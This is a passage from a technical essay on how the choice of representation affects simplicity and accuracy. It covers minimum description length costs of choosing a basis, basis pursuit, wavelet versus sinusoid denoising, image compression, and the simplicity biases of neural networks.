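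A description that lists coefficients must also name the basis they belong to. If all the bases get codes of equal length, the name takes about 5 bits at N = 8 and 602 at N = 1,024. Searching for a basis still shortens the description of the eight-point sine, which takes 70 bits in the Walsh basis plus 5 to name it, compared with 115 in the Haar basis. At N = 1,024, where a coefficient takes up to 26 bits, a search has to remove more than 23 coefficients before it shortens the description. The freedom to choose a basis therefore adds complexity, and a description that omits the choice understates its own complexity.

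A basis built from scratch takes far more bits to describe. An orthonormal basis for 1,024 points has 523,776 adjustable angles, which at 16 bits each come to about 8.4 million bits. Even if the new basis cut every signal from 16,384 bits to 26, a sender would need to send more than 500 signals to save as many bits as it took to describe the basis.

### How minimum description length charges for the choice

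Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle includes a charge for the choice. The total to minimise has three parts: the bits that name the model, the bits that give its parameters, and the bits that describe what the model leaves unexplained. Saito, in *Simultaneous noise suppression and signal compression using a library of orthonormal bases*, applied it to noisy signals. For each basis in a library, and each number k of coefficients kept, his method computes

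(3/2) k log₂ N + (N/2) log₂ (energy left over)

and picks the lowest value. Of the 3/2, one log₂ N says which coefficient it is and the other half gives its value, because the best precision is of the order of 1/√N.

At N = 1,024, encoding a coefficient takes 15 bits, so the method keeps one only if it removes at least about 2% of the remaining energy. In pure noise of variance σ², that is about 21σ². The largest of 1,024 noise coefficients has an average energy of only about 12σ², so in a fixed basis the method rarely keeps noise. When Saito applied it to 4,096 values of pure noise, it kept no coefficients in any basis. Given a noisy signal made of flat blocks, it chose a basis from the Haar packet tree and kept 63 of 2,048 coefficients, without prior information that the signal was blocky.

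Saito's score leaves out the bits that name the basis. His library typically has 5 to 20 entries, so naming one takes at most 4.3 bits, the same number for every entry. But many of the entries are chosen by a best-basis search, and the score doesn't count the bits needed to identify the basis that the search chose. For a record of natural radioactivity in an oil well, with N = 1,024, the method chose a wavelet packet basis and 77 coefficients. The coefficients took 1,155 bits, and naming the basis with equal-length codes would add another 602. Leaving these bits out gives the searched bases an unfair advantage over the fixed ones in the same library. Saito also recommends adding as many versions of two-dimensional wavelets as computing time allows, which is risky for the same reason.

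Roos, Myllymäki and Rissanen, in *MDL Denoising Revisited*, treat a similar omission as a serious error. They count each choice of which coefficients to keep as a separate class of models, so n coefficients give 2ⁿ classes. Statisticians usually ignore the code length needed to name a class, which is harmless when there are only a few classes. Roos and colleagues call this length crucial here, and set it to the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k coefficients out of n. Their formula can give as short a total code length for keeping nearly all the coefficients as for keeping nearly none, so pure noise could pass for a perfectly regular signal. They prevent this by never keeping more than 95% of the coefficients.

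A code length can also replace entropy inside the tree search, as in *Parsimony and Wavelet Methods for Denoising* (Krim, Pesquet and Schick, 1998). Apart from terms that depend only on the noise, each coefficient adds either its misfit when treated as noise or a fixed log N, whichever is less. The code length is still a sum over coefficients, so the bottom-up comparison still works. *Ideal Denoising in an Orthonormal Basis Chosen from a Library of Bases* (Donoho and Johnstone, 1994) also extends the best-basis method to noisy data and reports near-ideal denoising.

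In this approach, what counts as noise depends on the library. *MDL denoising* defines noise as the part of the data that can't be compressed. If the library contains only sinusoids, the high harmonics of a noisy step are so small that encoding them takes more bits than it saves, so they count as noise although they belong to the jump. Adding wavelets to the library makes them part of the signal.

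Prior knowledge about the source affects the length of each basis's name, because likelier bases get shorter names. In Saito's example, the signal is known to consist of blocks that line up with the Haar wavelets, so the Haar basis has probability 1 and a name of length zero, and all other bases are excluded.

### Pooling wavelets and sinusoids

A best-basis search must choose one orthonormal basis, but some signals, such as the sine with the step added, require elements from two. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) combine several bases into sets they call dictionaries.

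At N = 1,024, pooling adds only one bit per term, because identifying a member of the pooled set takes 11 bits instead of 10. The sine with the step added then takes 53 bits for its two terms, compared with more than 9,000 bits in sinusoids alone. Pooling all the wavelet packets from the tree adds about 3.5 bits per coefficient. The total added is less than the 602 bits needed to name one basis, unless the description has more than about 170 coefficients.

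There are about 2⁸⁸ ways to choose ten members out of 2,048, so nobody can try them all. Basis pursuit avoids this search by choosing, among all descriptions that reproduce the signal exactly, the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, rather than the one with the fewest nonzero coefficients. This is a linear programming problem, for which fast methods exist. Minimising the sum of squares would be easier still, but it spreads the weight over almost every member that overlaps with the signal.

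These are the sums of absolute values for the eight-point step and sine, added together and subtracted.

| Description | Step plus sine | Step minus sine |
|---|---|---|
| One wavelet and one sinusoid | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| Haar wavelets only | 6.95 | 3.54 |
| Sinusoids only | 6.83 | 2.83 |

For the step plus the sine, the two-term description has a lower total than any other. To prove this, let w and u be the widest wavelet and the sine, each scaled to length one. Their inner product is 0.854, so the function y = (w + u) / 1.854 has an inner product of 1 with both w and u. Its inner product with every other member of the pooled set is smaller than 1 in absolute value. The inner product of y with the signal therefore can't exceed the sum of the coefficients' absolute values in any description. That inner product is 2.83 + 2 = 4.83, which equals the sum for the two-term description and is less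 than the sum for any other.

Basis pursuit, which minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, misses the two-term description of the step minus the sine because four sinusoids give a lower sum. The step and the sine nearly cancel, so their difference is small, but the two-term description needs two large coefficients of opposite sign, and their absolute values add up to a large sum. The sum is a convenient substitute for the number of terms, but it can give a different answer.

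Basis pursuit did well in Chen and colleagues' experiments. One signal consisted of a spike, a sinusoid and four neighbouring wavelet packets, and basis pursuit found all six components. The best-basis search could not represent the spike and the sinusoid together. Matching pursuit, which adds one member of the dictionary at a time and never revises earlier choices, confused the four neighbouring packets. Chen and colleagues had built this signal from members of the dictionary, so the result is weak evidence for how well basis pursuit works on signals for which nobody has the right dictionary. The computation was also heavy for its time. A signal of 8,192 values with a wavelet packet dictionary led to a linear program with 212,992 unknowns.

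### When the sparsest description is unique

If several descriptions are equally short, the data do not determine which one to use. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) ask in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* when, if ever, the sparsest solution is unique.

Let s be the size of the smallest set of members that has a weighted sum of zero with nonzero weights. A description with fewer than s/2 terms is then shorter than any other description of the same function. To see why, suppose that a function has two different descriptions, with p terms and q terms. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most p + q members that equals zero, so p + q is at least s. If p is less than s/2, q must be greater than s/2.

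For spikes and complex sinusoids at N = 1,024, the smallest such set is the comb's 32 spikes and 32 frequencies, which gives the same limit as Elad and Bruckstein's bound. Basis pursuit is certain to find the shortest description if that description has at most 29 terms.

The guarantee fails for wavelets and sinusoids because both bases contain the constant, and removing the duplicate doesn't help much. The eight-point square wave (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1) is the sum of two half-width wavelets, and also of a cosine and a sine of frequency 2. Both descriptions have two coefficients of size 2, so they tie whether we count terms or add absolute values. They are the same hypothesis over the eight points and differ only if extended beyond them, where the sinusoids continue and the wavelets are zero.

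### A prior over representations

A Bayesian can avoid choosing a representation by putting a prior over representations and another over the functions within each. The forum post *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* recommends this structure for scientific theories in general. Each broad theory gets the same prior probability, which is then divided among the specific hypotheses it contains, as in Kelly's example of a simple and a complex theory.

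Suppose that wavelets and sinusoids each get probability 1/2, and that within each basis a function with a description of b bits gets 2⁻ᵇ. At N = 1,024 the step then has a probability of just over 2⁻²⁷, nearly all of it from wavelets. The wave has the same probability, nearly all of it from sinusoids. Each costs 27 bits instead of 26, so for one extra bit both functions are simple. (This is the invariance theorem on a small scale, with a one-bit translator.)

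Averaging over a library can also take far fewer bits than naming one of its members. About 38% of the 2⁶⁰² bases in the Haar packet tree contain the widest wavelet, and the rest of the basis doesn't matter to the step. If all the bases are equally probable, the step's total probability is about 2⁻²⁷·⁴, which corresponds to a code length of about 27.4 bits. A sender who had to name one complete basis with equal-length codes would need 628 bits, 602 of them to specify the whole basis even though the step uses only a small part of it. A signal that needs a particular choice in every part of the tree would still need most of those 602 bits under averaging.

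### Whether the library brings the language back

Somebody has to write the library, and relativists can object that this only moves the choice of language from the basis to the library. Saito describes his method as free from subjective judgements, but he also states that minimum description length needs a collection of models and can only pick the best one in it. A library could just as well contain Goodman-style sinusoids, each multiplied by the step, and no ordinary sinusoids.

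The prior over the library raises the problem Kelly found in dividing probability between theories, because weighting every basis equally can give a different answer from weighting every kind of basis equally. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* concedes that it is unclear what should count as a high-level theory. For example, Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. The author hopes to find a privileged division in how theories describe the fundamental objects in the world. A commenter replies that one can write a universal machine that takes such descriptions as input, which would make the division another choice of language.

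The usual answer is that the dependence on prior odds shrinks as data accumulate. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against wavelets amount to about 10 bits, however long the signal is, while the evidence grows with every measurement. Suppose the signal is a step from −0.5 to 0.5, in noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best multiple of the sine misses 19% of the step's energy, so each sample gives an average of about 0.034 bits of evidence for the best multiple of the widest wavelet over the sine. Around 290 samples are enough to cancel the prior odds, and odds of a million to one would take twice as many.

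This is a good answer for a short, fixed list of bases, but it can fail when the library grows with the signal. In the wavelet packet tree, naming a basis with equal-length codes takes 0.59 bits per sample, so a gain of 0.034 bits per sample is never enough to offset it. The outcome changes if the sender instead goes down the tree and uses one bit at each list to say "split" or "stop". At N = 1,024 the Haar basis then takes 19 bits to name and the Walsh basis takes 1,023, and each doubling of N adds only two bits to the name of the Haar basis. The code for the library can therefore matter at any sample size. Averaging over bases, or pooling their members, reduces this problem because the sender doesn't have to encode choices that the signal doesn't use.

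More data also can't make up for a library with no suitable representation. A learner can instead build new representations from the data, as neural networks do when they learn their own features, but it then needs enough data to justify them.

Data also cannot choose between representations that differ only in what they imply about unobserved cases. If a library gives equal weight to ordinary sinusoids and to sinusoids multiplied by the step, the green and grue hypotheses start out equally probable and remain so until someone, after 2050, examines an emerald that nobody had examined before.

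## How much accuracy an unsuited basis costs

If wavelets and sinusoids were only two notations, describing the same data in either would lead to the same predictions. Statisticians can test whether the predictions match by measuring how accurately each basis recovers a known function from noisy samples.

### Recovering a function from noisy samples

Suppose someone measures an unknown function f at N evenly spaced points, and every measurement contains an independent error drawn from a bell curve:

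yᵢ = f(tᵢ) + σzᵢ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and zᵢ is a draw with standard deviation 1. In *Minimax Estimation via Wavelet Shrinkage*, Donoho and Johnstone (1998) set the task of estimating f with a small mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the estimate and f, averaged over the whole function and over repetitions of the noise. A method that does this well also predicts new measurements at the same points well.

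Keeping every coefficient exactly as measured reproduces the data, with a mean squared error of σ², in any orthonormal basis. The basis is therefore only a notation until some coefficients are left out. As in the derivation of Akaike's penalty, keeping k coefficients keeps kσ² of noise energy on average, whether they belong to wavelets or to sinusoids. Leaving out a coefficient removes its noise but also its part of the function, so a coefficient is worth keeping only if its true value a is larger than σ in absolute value. Statisticians imagine an oracle who identifies these coefficients. With the oracle's help, the expected total squared error over all N points is the sum, over all coefficients, of the smaller of a² and σ².

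Gonçalves (2014), in *An Introduction to Sparse Representations and Compressive Sensing*, gives an example with 64 coefficients, of which ten are non-zero and six are above the noise level. Keeping all 64 gives a total squared error of 64σ². Keeping only those six gives 6σ² plus the summed squares of the other four non-zero coefficients, for a total below 10σ².

The next table gives the total squared error with an oracle's help for N = 1,024 and σ = 1. The steps go from 1 to −1 and the sines have amplitude 1. The raw data have a total squared error of 1,024.

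| Function | Haar wavelets | Sinusoids |
|---|---|---|
| Step, jump at the midpoint | 1 | 29 |
| Step, jump one third of the way along | 11 | 46 |
| Sine, 1 cycle | 18 | 1 |
| Sine, 200 cycles | 390 | 1 |

For the first three functions, the unsuited basis multiplies the error by between 4 and 29, though it still removes more than 95% of the noise. The result is much worse for the fast sine, because its energy is spread over hundreds of narrow wavelets and most of their coefficients are smaller than the noise. Ignoring the data and guessing zero everywhere would give a total squared error of 512, and wavelets do only slightly better, even with an oracle's help. Smoother wavelets than Haar's separate frequencies better, but a steady tone like this would still be spread over a couple of hundred of them.

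### Thresholding

In practice there is no oracle, so people judge a coefficient by its measured size. Hard thresholding keeps the coefficients whose absolute value is above some threshold λ and sets the others to zero. Soft thresholding also moves the ones it keeps towards zero by λ. A standard choice is

λ = σ√(2 ln N)

because pure noise seldom produces a coefficient that large. At N = 1,024 the threshold is 3.72σ, and there is about an 82% chance that none of 1,024 noise coefficients exceeds it. The chance approaches 100% as N grows.

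If σ is unknown, *Wavelet Shrinkage* (Donoho, Johnstone and colleagues, 1995) estimates it from the coefficients of the narrowest wavelets. The estimate is the median absolute deviation of those coefficients divided by 0.6745, because half the draws from a bell curve lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre. This works if most of those coefficients contain only noise, which is already an assumption about the function.

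An example with eight points illustrates the method. The signal is a step from 3 to −3, and the noise is (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8, −0.4, 1.1, −0.9, 0.2). The data are their sum, (3.5, 1.8, 3.3, 3.8, −3.4, −1.9, −3.9, −2.8), and for σ = 1 the threshold is 2.04. The measured coefficients follow, with the members of each basis in the same order as in the earlier tables for eight points.

| Basis | Measured coefficients |
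|---|---|
| Haar wavelets | 0.14, **8.63**, −0.90, 0.70, 1.20, −0.35, −1.06, −0.78 |
| Sinusoids | 0.14, **2.42**, **7.24**, 0.35, −0.55, **4.48**, 0.04, −0.50 |

Hard thresholding keeps the numbers in bold. In wavelets it returns a step from 3.05 to −3.05, with a total squared error of 0.02, compared with 4.64 for the data. In sinusoids the error is 4.05, because the three coefficients it keeps still contain noise and it drops a fourth whose true value was 1.24. The wavelet result is partly luck, since the noise along the widest wavelet happened to be small. If the method kept the same coefficients every time, the error would average about 1 in wavelets and 4.5 in sinusoids. The same rule applied to the same data would still give a clearly better estimate in wavelets.

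Soft thresholding does worse here. It shrinks the step to 2.33 and −2.33, with an error of 3.6. Its attraction is a guarantee, which Gonçalves credits to Donoho and Johnstone:

total squared error ≤ (2 ln N + 1) × (σ² + the total squared error with an oracle)

At N = 1,024 the first factor is 14.9. It arises because the locations of the important coefficients are unknown. For the step with its jump at the midpoint, the guaranteed upper bound on the error is about 30 in wavelets and 445 in sinusoids. The actual error in wavelets is about 15, and nearly all of it comes from moving one large coefficient by 3.72.

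The guarantee holds in any orthonormal basis chosen before seeing the data, so a relativist can't complain that it favours a particular language. But it doesn't cover a basis tailored to the noisy data. Such a basis puts all the data into a single large coefficient, so hard thresholding keeps all the noise when it keeps that coefficient.

### How fast the error falls

Donoho and colleagues tried soft thresholding, using smoother wavelets than Haar's, on four artificial functions: *Bumps* (narrow peaks), *Blocks* (flat stretches with jumps between them), *HeaviSine* (a sine with two jumps) and *Doppler* (an oscillation whose frequency keeps changing). The reconstructions were almost free of noise and kept their sharp features. Smoothing splines, which fit a smooth curve through the data, blurred the jumps and still wiggled in places that should have been smooth. A Fourier method preserved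 the features but also much of the noise. These comparisons were made by eye. All four functions also behave differently in different places, which suits wavelets, and the results would have been very different for a steady tone.

The theory covers a class of functions at once. The total variation of a function is the sum of all its rises and falls, so a step from 1 to −1 has a total variation of 2, and one cycle of a sine with amplitude 1 has 4. A function of bounded variation may jump, as long as its total variation stays below some limit. Donoho and Johnstone give an example from seismology, the acoustic impedance of the ground, which jumps wherever one kind of rock meets another.

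They compare methods by their error on the worst function in the class. A method is linear if each estimated value is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights fixed in advance. Moving averages and smoothing splines are linear, and so is a Fourier series cut off at a frequency chosen beforehand. As N grows, the worst-case mean squared errors fall like this:

any linear method: no faster than N^(−1/2)

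wavelet thresholding: N^(−2/3)

No method of any kind has a faster rate than the second. (Bounded variation lies just outside the range of their sharpest theorem, but they say the rates carry over.)

| N | N^(−1/2) | N^(−2/3) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.0098 | 3.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.00098 | 0.000097 | 10 |

These numbers leave out the constants that multiply each rate, so they are not predictions of the error. If those constants are ignored, a linear method would need about 10,300 samples to match the accuracy of wavelet thresholding with 1,024.

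The slower rate comes from a compromise between reducing noise and preserving the jump. A moving average over m points reduces the noise energy per point to σ²/m, but it distorts about m of the N points near a jump, which adds an error proportional to m/N. The best choice of m is about √N, which makes both errors fall as N^(−1/2). A Fourier series cut off at frequency K requires the same compromise for a step, since the missing energy falls as 1/K while the remaining noise grows as K/N. Thresholding can keep narrow wavelets near the jump and drop them elsewhere.

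Estimating the step accurately requires both a suitable basis and choosing coefficients by size. The step's sinusoid coefficients fall as 1/k, so about √N of them are above the noise, and even an oracle's error can't fall faster than N^(−1/2). Wavelets chosen in advance don't help either, because nobody knows beforehand where the jump will be. Gonçalves lists the corresponding results without noise. For functions that are smooth except at a few jumps, the error after keeping S terms falls as 1/S for sinusoids, whether picked in advance or by size, and for wavelets picked in advance. The error falls faster only for wavelets picked by size.

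So the disadvantage of sinusoids grows with the number of samples, in accuracy as well as in description length. The exception is when the user is also allowed to write programs, because they can then switch to wavelets.

### When the constants decide

At N = 1,024 the constants can reverse the result. The mean squared errors below are for the step whose jump is one third of the way along, again with σ = 1 and with the constant function's coefficient always kept as measured.

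| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 1.00 |
| Haar wavelets, soft thresholding | 0.098 |
| Sinusoids up to the best cut-off frequency | 0.055 |
| Haar wavelets, hard thresholding | 0.030 |
| Haar wavelets, with an oracle | 0.011 |

Soft thresholding in the suited basis has a larger error than a Fourier series in the unsuited one. The comparison somewhat favors the Fourier series, because finding its best cut-off requires knowing the function. But the threshold is also too high for a signal this noisy, so it removes the medium-sized coefficients that describe the jump's exact position. With 65,536 samples, soft thresholding is more accurate, with an error of about 0.004 against 0.007 for the Fourier series.

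The theory allows for this, because the method with the standard threshold is optimal only up to factors of log N. At N = 1,024, the natural logarithm of N is 6.9, which is larger than the ratio of 3.2 between the two rates. Donoho and Johnstone avoid the logarithmic factor by tuning the threshold to the class of functions. They also describe SureShrink, a program that picks thresholds from the data.

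A wrong assumption about smoothness can reduce accuracy more than a wrong basis. Donoho and colleagues consider local averaging with a window whose width is right for functions with two well-behaved derivatives. If the function is only of bounded variation, the error falls as N^(−1/5). Ignoring constants, that is 0.25 at N = 1,024, compared with 0.0098 for the best rate. A window suited to functions with a limited slope gives N^(−1/3), or 0.10. They add that in practice people never know how smooth a function is, and that for some smoothness classes nobody could find out from data.

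### A best basis for a class of functions

In *Unconditional bases are optimal bases for data compression and for statistical estimation* (1993), Donoho proved that if an orthogonal basis is unconditional for a class of functions, it is optimal for recovering functions in that class from incomplete or inexact information, for compressing them, and for estimating them from noisy data. A basis is unconditional for a class if only the absolute sizes of a function's coefficients determine whether it belongs, and shrinking them never takes it out of the class (both up to a constant factor).

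Someone who assumes that a function belongs to a class wants the estimate to belong to it too. In an unconditional basis, soft thresholding shrinks the measured coefficients and, unless the noise is unusually large, leaves none of them bigger than its true value. The estimate is then about as smooth as the true function, even if no one specified how smooth that is. In a basis that isn't unconditional, shrinking a coefficient can introduce wiggles that the class excludes, just as removing the high frequencies from a step function produces wiggles beside the jump.

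Smooth wavelets are an unconditional basis for many classes at once, including most of the usual smoothness classes. This lets Donoho and colleagues use one method that comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error for each of them, though they accept that it is exactly optimal for none. A method designed for one class can do better. For example, if the class limits the average squared size of a derivative, a Fourier method attains the lowest possible worst-case error for large N, including the constant.

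The theorem applies to a class of functions chosen in advance, and the choice of class is an assumption about the world. Sinusoids are unconditional for the class of functions whose sinusoid coefficients have absolute values that add up to less than some limit, which is a natural class for someone who expects a few steady tones. Anyone can define a similar class for a tailored basis, or for sinusoids multiplied by Goodman's step, and that basis will be optimal for that class by the same theorem. A relativist can therefore accept every result so far and say that the arbitrary choice has moved from the basis to the class.

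A class is easier to argue about, though. A geologist can check by drilling whether the ground consists of layers with sharp boundaries, and if it does, wavelets suit it whatever notation the geologist uses. So the rates are good evidence for Sober and Norton's position that the right language reflects knowledge of the subject, and they show how much accuracy we lose by ignoring that knowledge. The benefit of a suitable basis disappears if the world has no such structure. If the function itself consists of 1,024 independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, then with σ = 1 and an oracle's help, the total squared error is about 528 on average in every basis chosen beforehand.

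### Images

Photographs contain many edges, so wavelets should suit them better than sinusoids. Gonçalves tests this on one picture by keeping 1% of its coefficients. The sinusoids come from the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier basis that uses only cosines.

| Coefficients kept (1%) | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Cosines, lowest frequencies | 0.075 |
| Cosines, largest coefficients | 0.057 |
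| Wavelets, largest coefficients | 0.031 |

Choosing the largest cosine coefficients instead of the lowest frequencies reduces the error by about a quarter, and switching to wavelets nearly halves the remaining error. The comparison doesn't count the bits needed to identify the largest coefficients, but the methods in the last two rows both need them.

Image compression standards use both bases. JPEG, from the 1980s, applies the cosine transform to blocks of eight by eight pixels, while JPEG2000 uses wavelets. Gonçalves estimates that, in practice, wavelets cut the file size by about half for the same quality. This gain is useful but far smaller than the difference between one coefficient and hundreds, because cutting a picture into small blocks already makes the cosines local, and real edges seldom line up with the wavelets.

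Gonçalves tests noise removal on a standard artificial image of a cross-section of a head, made up of flat regions with sharp outlines. The noisy image has an error of 25.0. Thresholding its wavelet coefficients reduces the error to 11.0. Removing its high frequencies, which uses the unsuited basis, raises the error to 42.6 because the filter destroys more of the outlines than of the noise. The gap would be smaller for most photographs, since this image is almost ideal for wavelets. A gentler filter would also have done less damage.

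Curvelets, which Emmanuel Candès and Donoho developed, are better fixed building blocks for such images than wavelets. An edge in a picture is a curve, and following it takes many small wavelets because they have no preferred direction. Curvelets are long, thin and oriented, with a width of about the square of their length. For an image that is smooth except along smooth outlines, the squared error after S terms falls as S^(−1/2) for sinusoids, S^(−1) for wavelets and, apart from a logarithmic factor, S^(−2) for curvelets. Each improvement came from building a further fact about pictures into the functions.

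Neural networks can now learn such facts from large collections of photographs, and they compress images and remove noise better than fixed bases such as cosines and wavelets. This supports the view that the representation should be chosen from data, though most of the data come from other pictures. The network uses what it learned from those pictures to clean up a new noisy photograph, just as an astronomer uses knowledge of the moon to predict a tide.

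## Which functions neural networks treat as simple

A neural network large enough to clean up photographs can also fit pure noise. When it predicts well on new data, something must have led it to a suitable function among the many that fit its training data. If all successful networks favoured the same functions, that shared bias might reflect a simplicity that belongs to the functions themselves, regardless of the language used to describe them. Experiments only partly support this idea. Standard networks tend to learn smooth functions, but this tendency changes when researchers alter the network's components or the encoding of its inputs.

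### Drawing the weights at random

A network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and an adjustable offset, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. The best-known activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training usually works by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples fastest.

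With one input and one layer of ReLUs, a network can only draw a line made of straight pieces, with at most one bend per unit. Two units are enough for the eight-point step. If the points are numbered 1 to 8,

f(x) = 1 − 2 ReLU(x − 4) + 2 ReLU(x − 5)

equals 1 up to x = 4 and −1 from x = 5 onwards. Two units would still be enough for a thousand points. A wave needs at least one bend for every peak and trough, so a wave with 200 cycles needs at least 400 units. The network therefore has building blocks of its own, which are neither wavelets nor sinusoids.

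The functions that training finds depend on the network's inductive bias, so we can't predict them by counting units. Inductive bias is whatever makes a network more likely to learn one function than another that fits the data equally well. Part of this bias comes from the architecture, which is the arrangement of the units and their activation functions. To measure that part, researchers draw all the weights at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many times. The architecture is biased towards the functions that turn up most often. These frequencies act as prior probabilities if, among the functions that fit the data, training finds each one with a probability roughly proportional to its frequency.

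### Low frequencies first

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman et al., 2019) reported that ReLU networks fit the low-frequency parts of a function earlier in training than the high-frequency parts. Frequency here describes the function from inputs to outputs, and Teney, Hartmann and colleagues warn in *Neural Redshift* (2024) against confusing it with frequency in the inputs. A photograph with sharp edges contains high frequencies, but a function that labels photographs has a low frequency if similar photographs usually get the same label.

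A year later Matthew Tancik and colleagues showed that a designer can change this preference by passing the inputs through sines and cosines before they reach the network, which then learns fine detail much better. If one of the resulting inputs is a sine with 200 cycles, the network can reproduce the 200-cycle wave with a single weight instead of 400 bends. The fast wave becomes as easy for the network as a straight line, just as a function becomes sparse in a basis that contains it.

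### Simple functions of seven bits

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured which functions a network tends to produce on a problem small enough to analyse closely. A Boolean function of seven bits gives the answer 0 or 1 for each of 128 possible inputs, so its answers form a string of 128 bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 units. They measured each function's complexity, K, by how well Lempel–Ziv, a standard data compression method, compresses its string.

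The probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity K rose, roughly as 2^(−K). The exact rate matters because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. At a rate of 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability of each function instead fell as 2^(−0.8K), the total at each level would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 120 would together be about a million times as probable as those of complexity 20. Any one simple function would still be more probable than any one complex function, but the network would nearly always produce a complex one.

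Mingard and colleagues weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by using an S-shaped activation function, tanh, and drawing the weights from a wider range. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker preferences on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference predicted much worse than those with the stronger one, even though the weaker preference still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

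The researchers also used the random draws to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks find. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity by a term for how well functions at that level can fit the target, and the result captured the main trends. This is good evidence that, in this small problem, most of the preference comes from the architecture and little from gradient descent. On two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), a wider range of weights again made predictions worse. Those problems were too large for the same calculation, so the evidence there is less direct.

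### Whether the order of the inputs matters

The Lempel–Ziv score depends on the order in which the 128 inputs are listed. One common version reads the string of outputs from left to right, repeatedly cuts off the shortest phrase not seen before, and counts the phrases. In the usual counting order, the function that returns the first bit gives 64 zeros and then 64 ones, which makes 21 phrases. The function that returns the fourth bit gives alternating runs of eight zeros and eight ones, which makes 27. This difference is not trivial, since no string of 128 bits can give more than 36 new phrases. But if every first-layer unit receives all seven input bits and the weights come from the same distribution, the bits are interchangeable and the two functions are equally probable.

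Choosing the order freely could change a function's score much more. Any function that equals 1 for half of the inputs gives 64 zeros and then 64 ones when the inputs are listed in a suitable order. Reordering the list changes a function's score but not how often random weights produce that function. Mingard and colleagues report that other measures of complexity give similar results, which suggests that their main finding doesn't depend on the order they used.

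One measure of simplicity in Mingard (2025), *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, is the length of the shortest formula that expresses the function by joining clauses with "or", such as "(bit 1 and not bit 3) or (bit 2 and bit 5)". The function that returns the first bit and the function that returns the fourth bit both have formulas of length one. For a simplified network whose weights take only certain values, Mingard proves that architectures correspond one to one to formulas of this kind, and shows that random weights are exponentially biased towards functions with short formulas.

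Both this measure and the network's preference still depend on what the bits stand for. The parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the seven bits are 1. A programmer can write it in one short line, but its shortest formula of this kind has 64 clauses with seven bits each. If we replace the first bit with the parity of all seven and keep the other six, no information is lost, because the old first bit is the parity of the seven new bits. A network that receives the new bits can compute the parity of the old ones just by returning its first input, but it has to compute a parity to recover the old first bit.

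Each encoding can be defined in terms of the other, as green and grue can. Here the choice between them changes which functions the network can learn from few examples, as well as the length of a description.

### Changing the network's components

Teney and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of a network produce the preference for simple functions. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs and recorded the output on a grid of 64 by 64 points. They scored each function by its average frequency when written in sinusoids, its average degree when written in Chebyshev polynomials (a standard set of orthogonal polynomials), and the number of Lempel–Ziv phrases after rounding the outputs to ten levels. Both averages are weighted by the size of the coefficients.

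ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions by all these scores, however many layers they had and however large their weights. With tanh, bell-shaped or sine activation functions, complexity rose sharply as the weights or the number of layers grew. In a single ReLU unit, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten without changing the shape of the curve, while in a sine unit it fits ten times as many waves into the same space.

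Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low with every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer to a standard spread, removed the effect of large weights. Multiplying internal values together, as language models do in their attention layers, raised complexity. The number of units per layer did not affect complexity.

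Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its parameters are the amplitudes and phases of a sum of sinusoids, and when they are set at random, the network produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it is practically useless for prediction. As in signal estimation, a set of building blocks helps only when combined with a preference among them.

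The researchers tested whether a network's preference before training affects what it learns, using a task with sums of whole numbers. The label depends on the remainder after dividing the sum by 10, 7 or 4, and a smaller divisor makes the label change more often. ReLU networks could fit the training examples perfectly in every version, but they predicted new cases well only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned every version when the activation's input was scaled suitably, with smaller divisors needing a larger scale. Other activation functions failed at any scale, so these scores leave out something that matters for prediction.

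The study checked whether the Lempel–Ziv score depends on the order of the grid points, and found very little difference between snake, zig-zag and spiral paths. This is a weak test, because all these paths mostly move between nearby points. If the points were listed in random order, even a step function would look like noise.

The same components have similar effects in a language model. Copies of GPT-2 with random weights produced fairly repetitive sequences of words and word fragments. Replacing the usual activation function with a ReLU made the sequences more repetitive, and replacing it with tanh or a sine made them less repetitive.

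### An activation function for each task

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned a new activation function for each task to test whether ReLU networks have the right preference for every problem. If they did, no other activation function could do much better. Each learned function was defined by its height at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve predictions on examples left out of that training. Each round began with new random weights so that the function would not suit just one starting point.

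For classifying images, the ReLU was close to the best they could find. The learned curves improved accuracy slightly on two of four standard data sets and hardly at all on the others. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended near the GELU, a widely used smooth version of the ReLU. When it started from a flat line, it ended with curves shaped like wavelets, which did about as well, so quite different curves can suit the same task.

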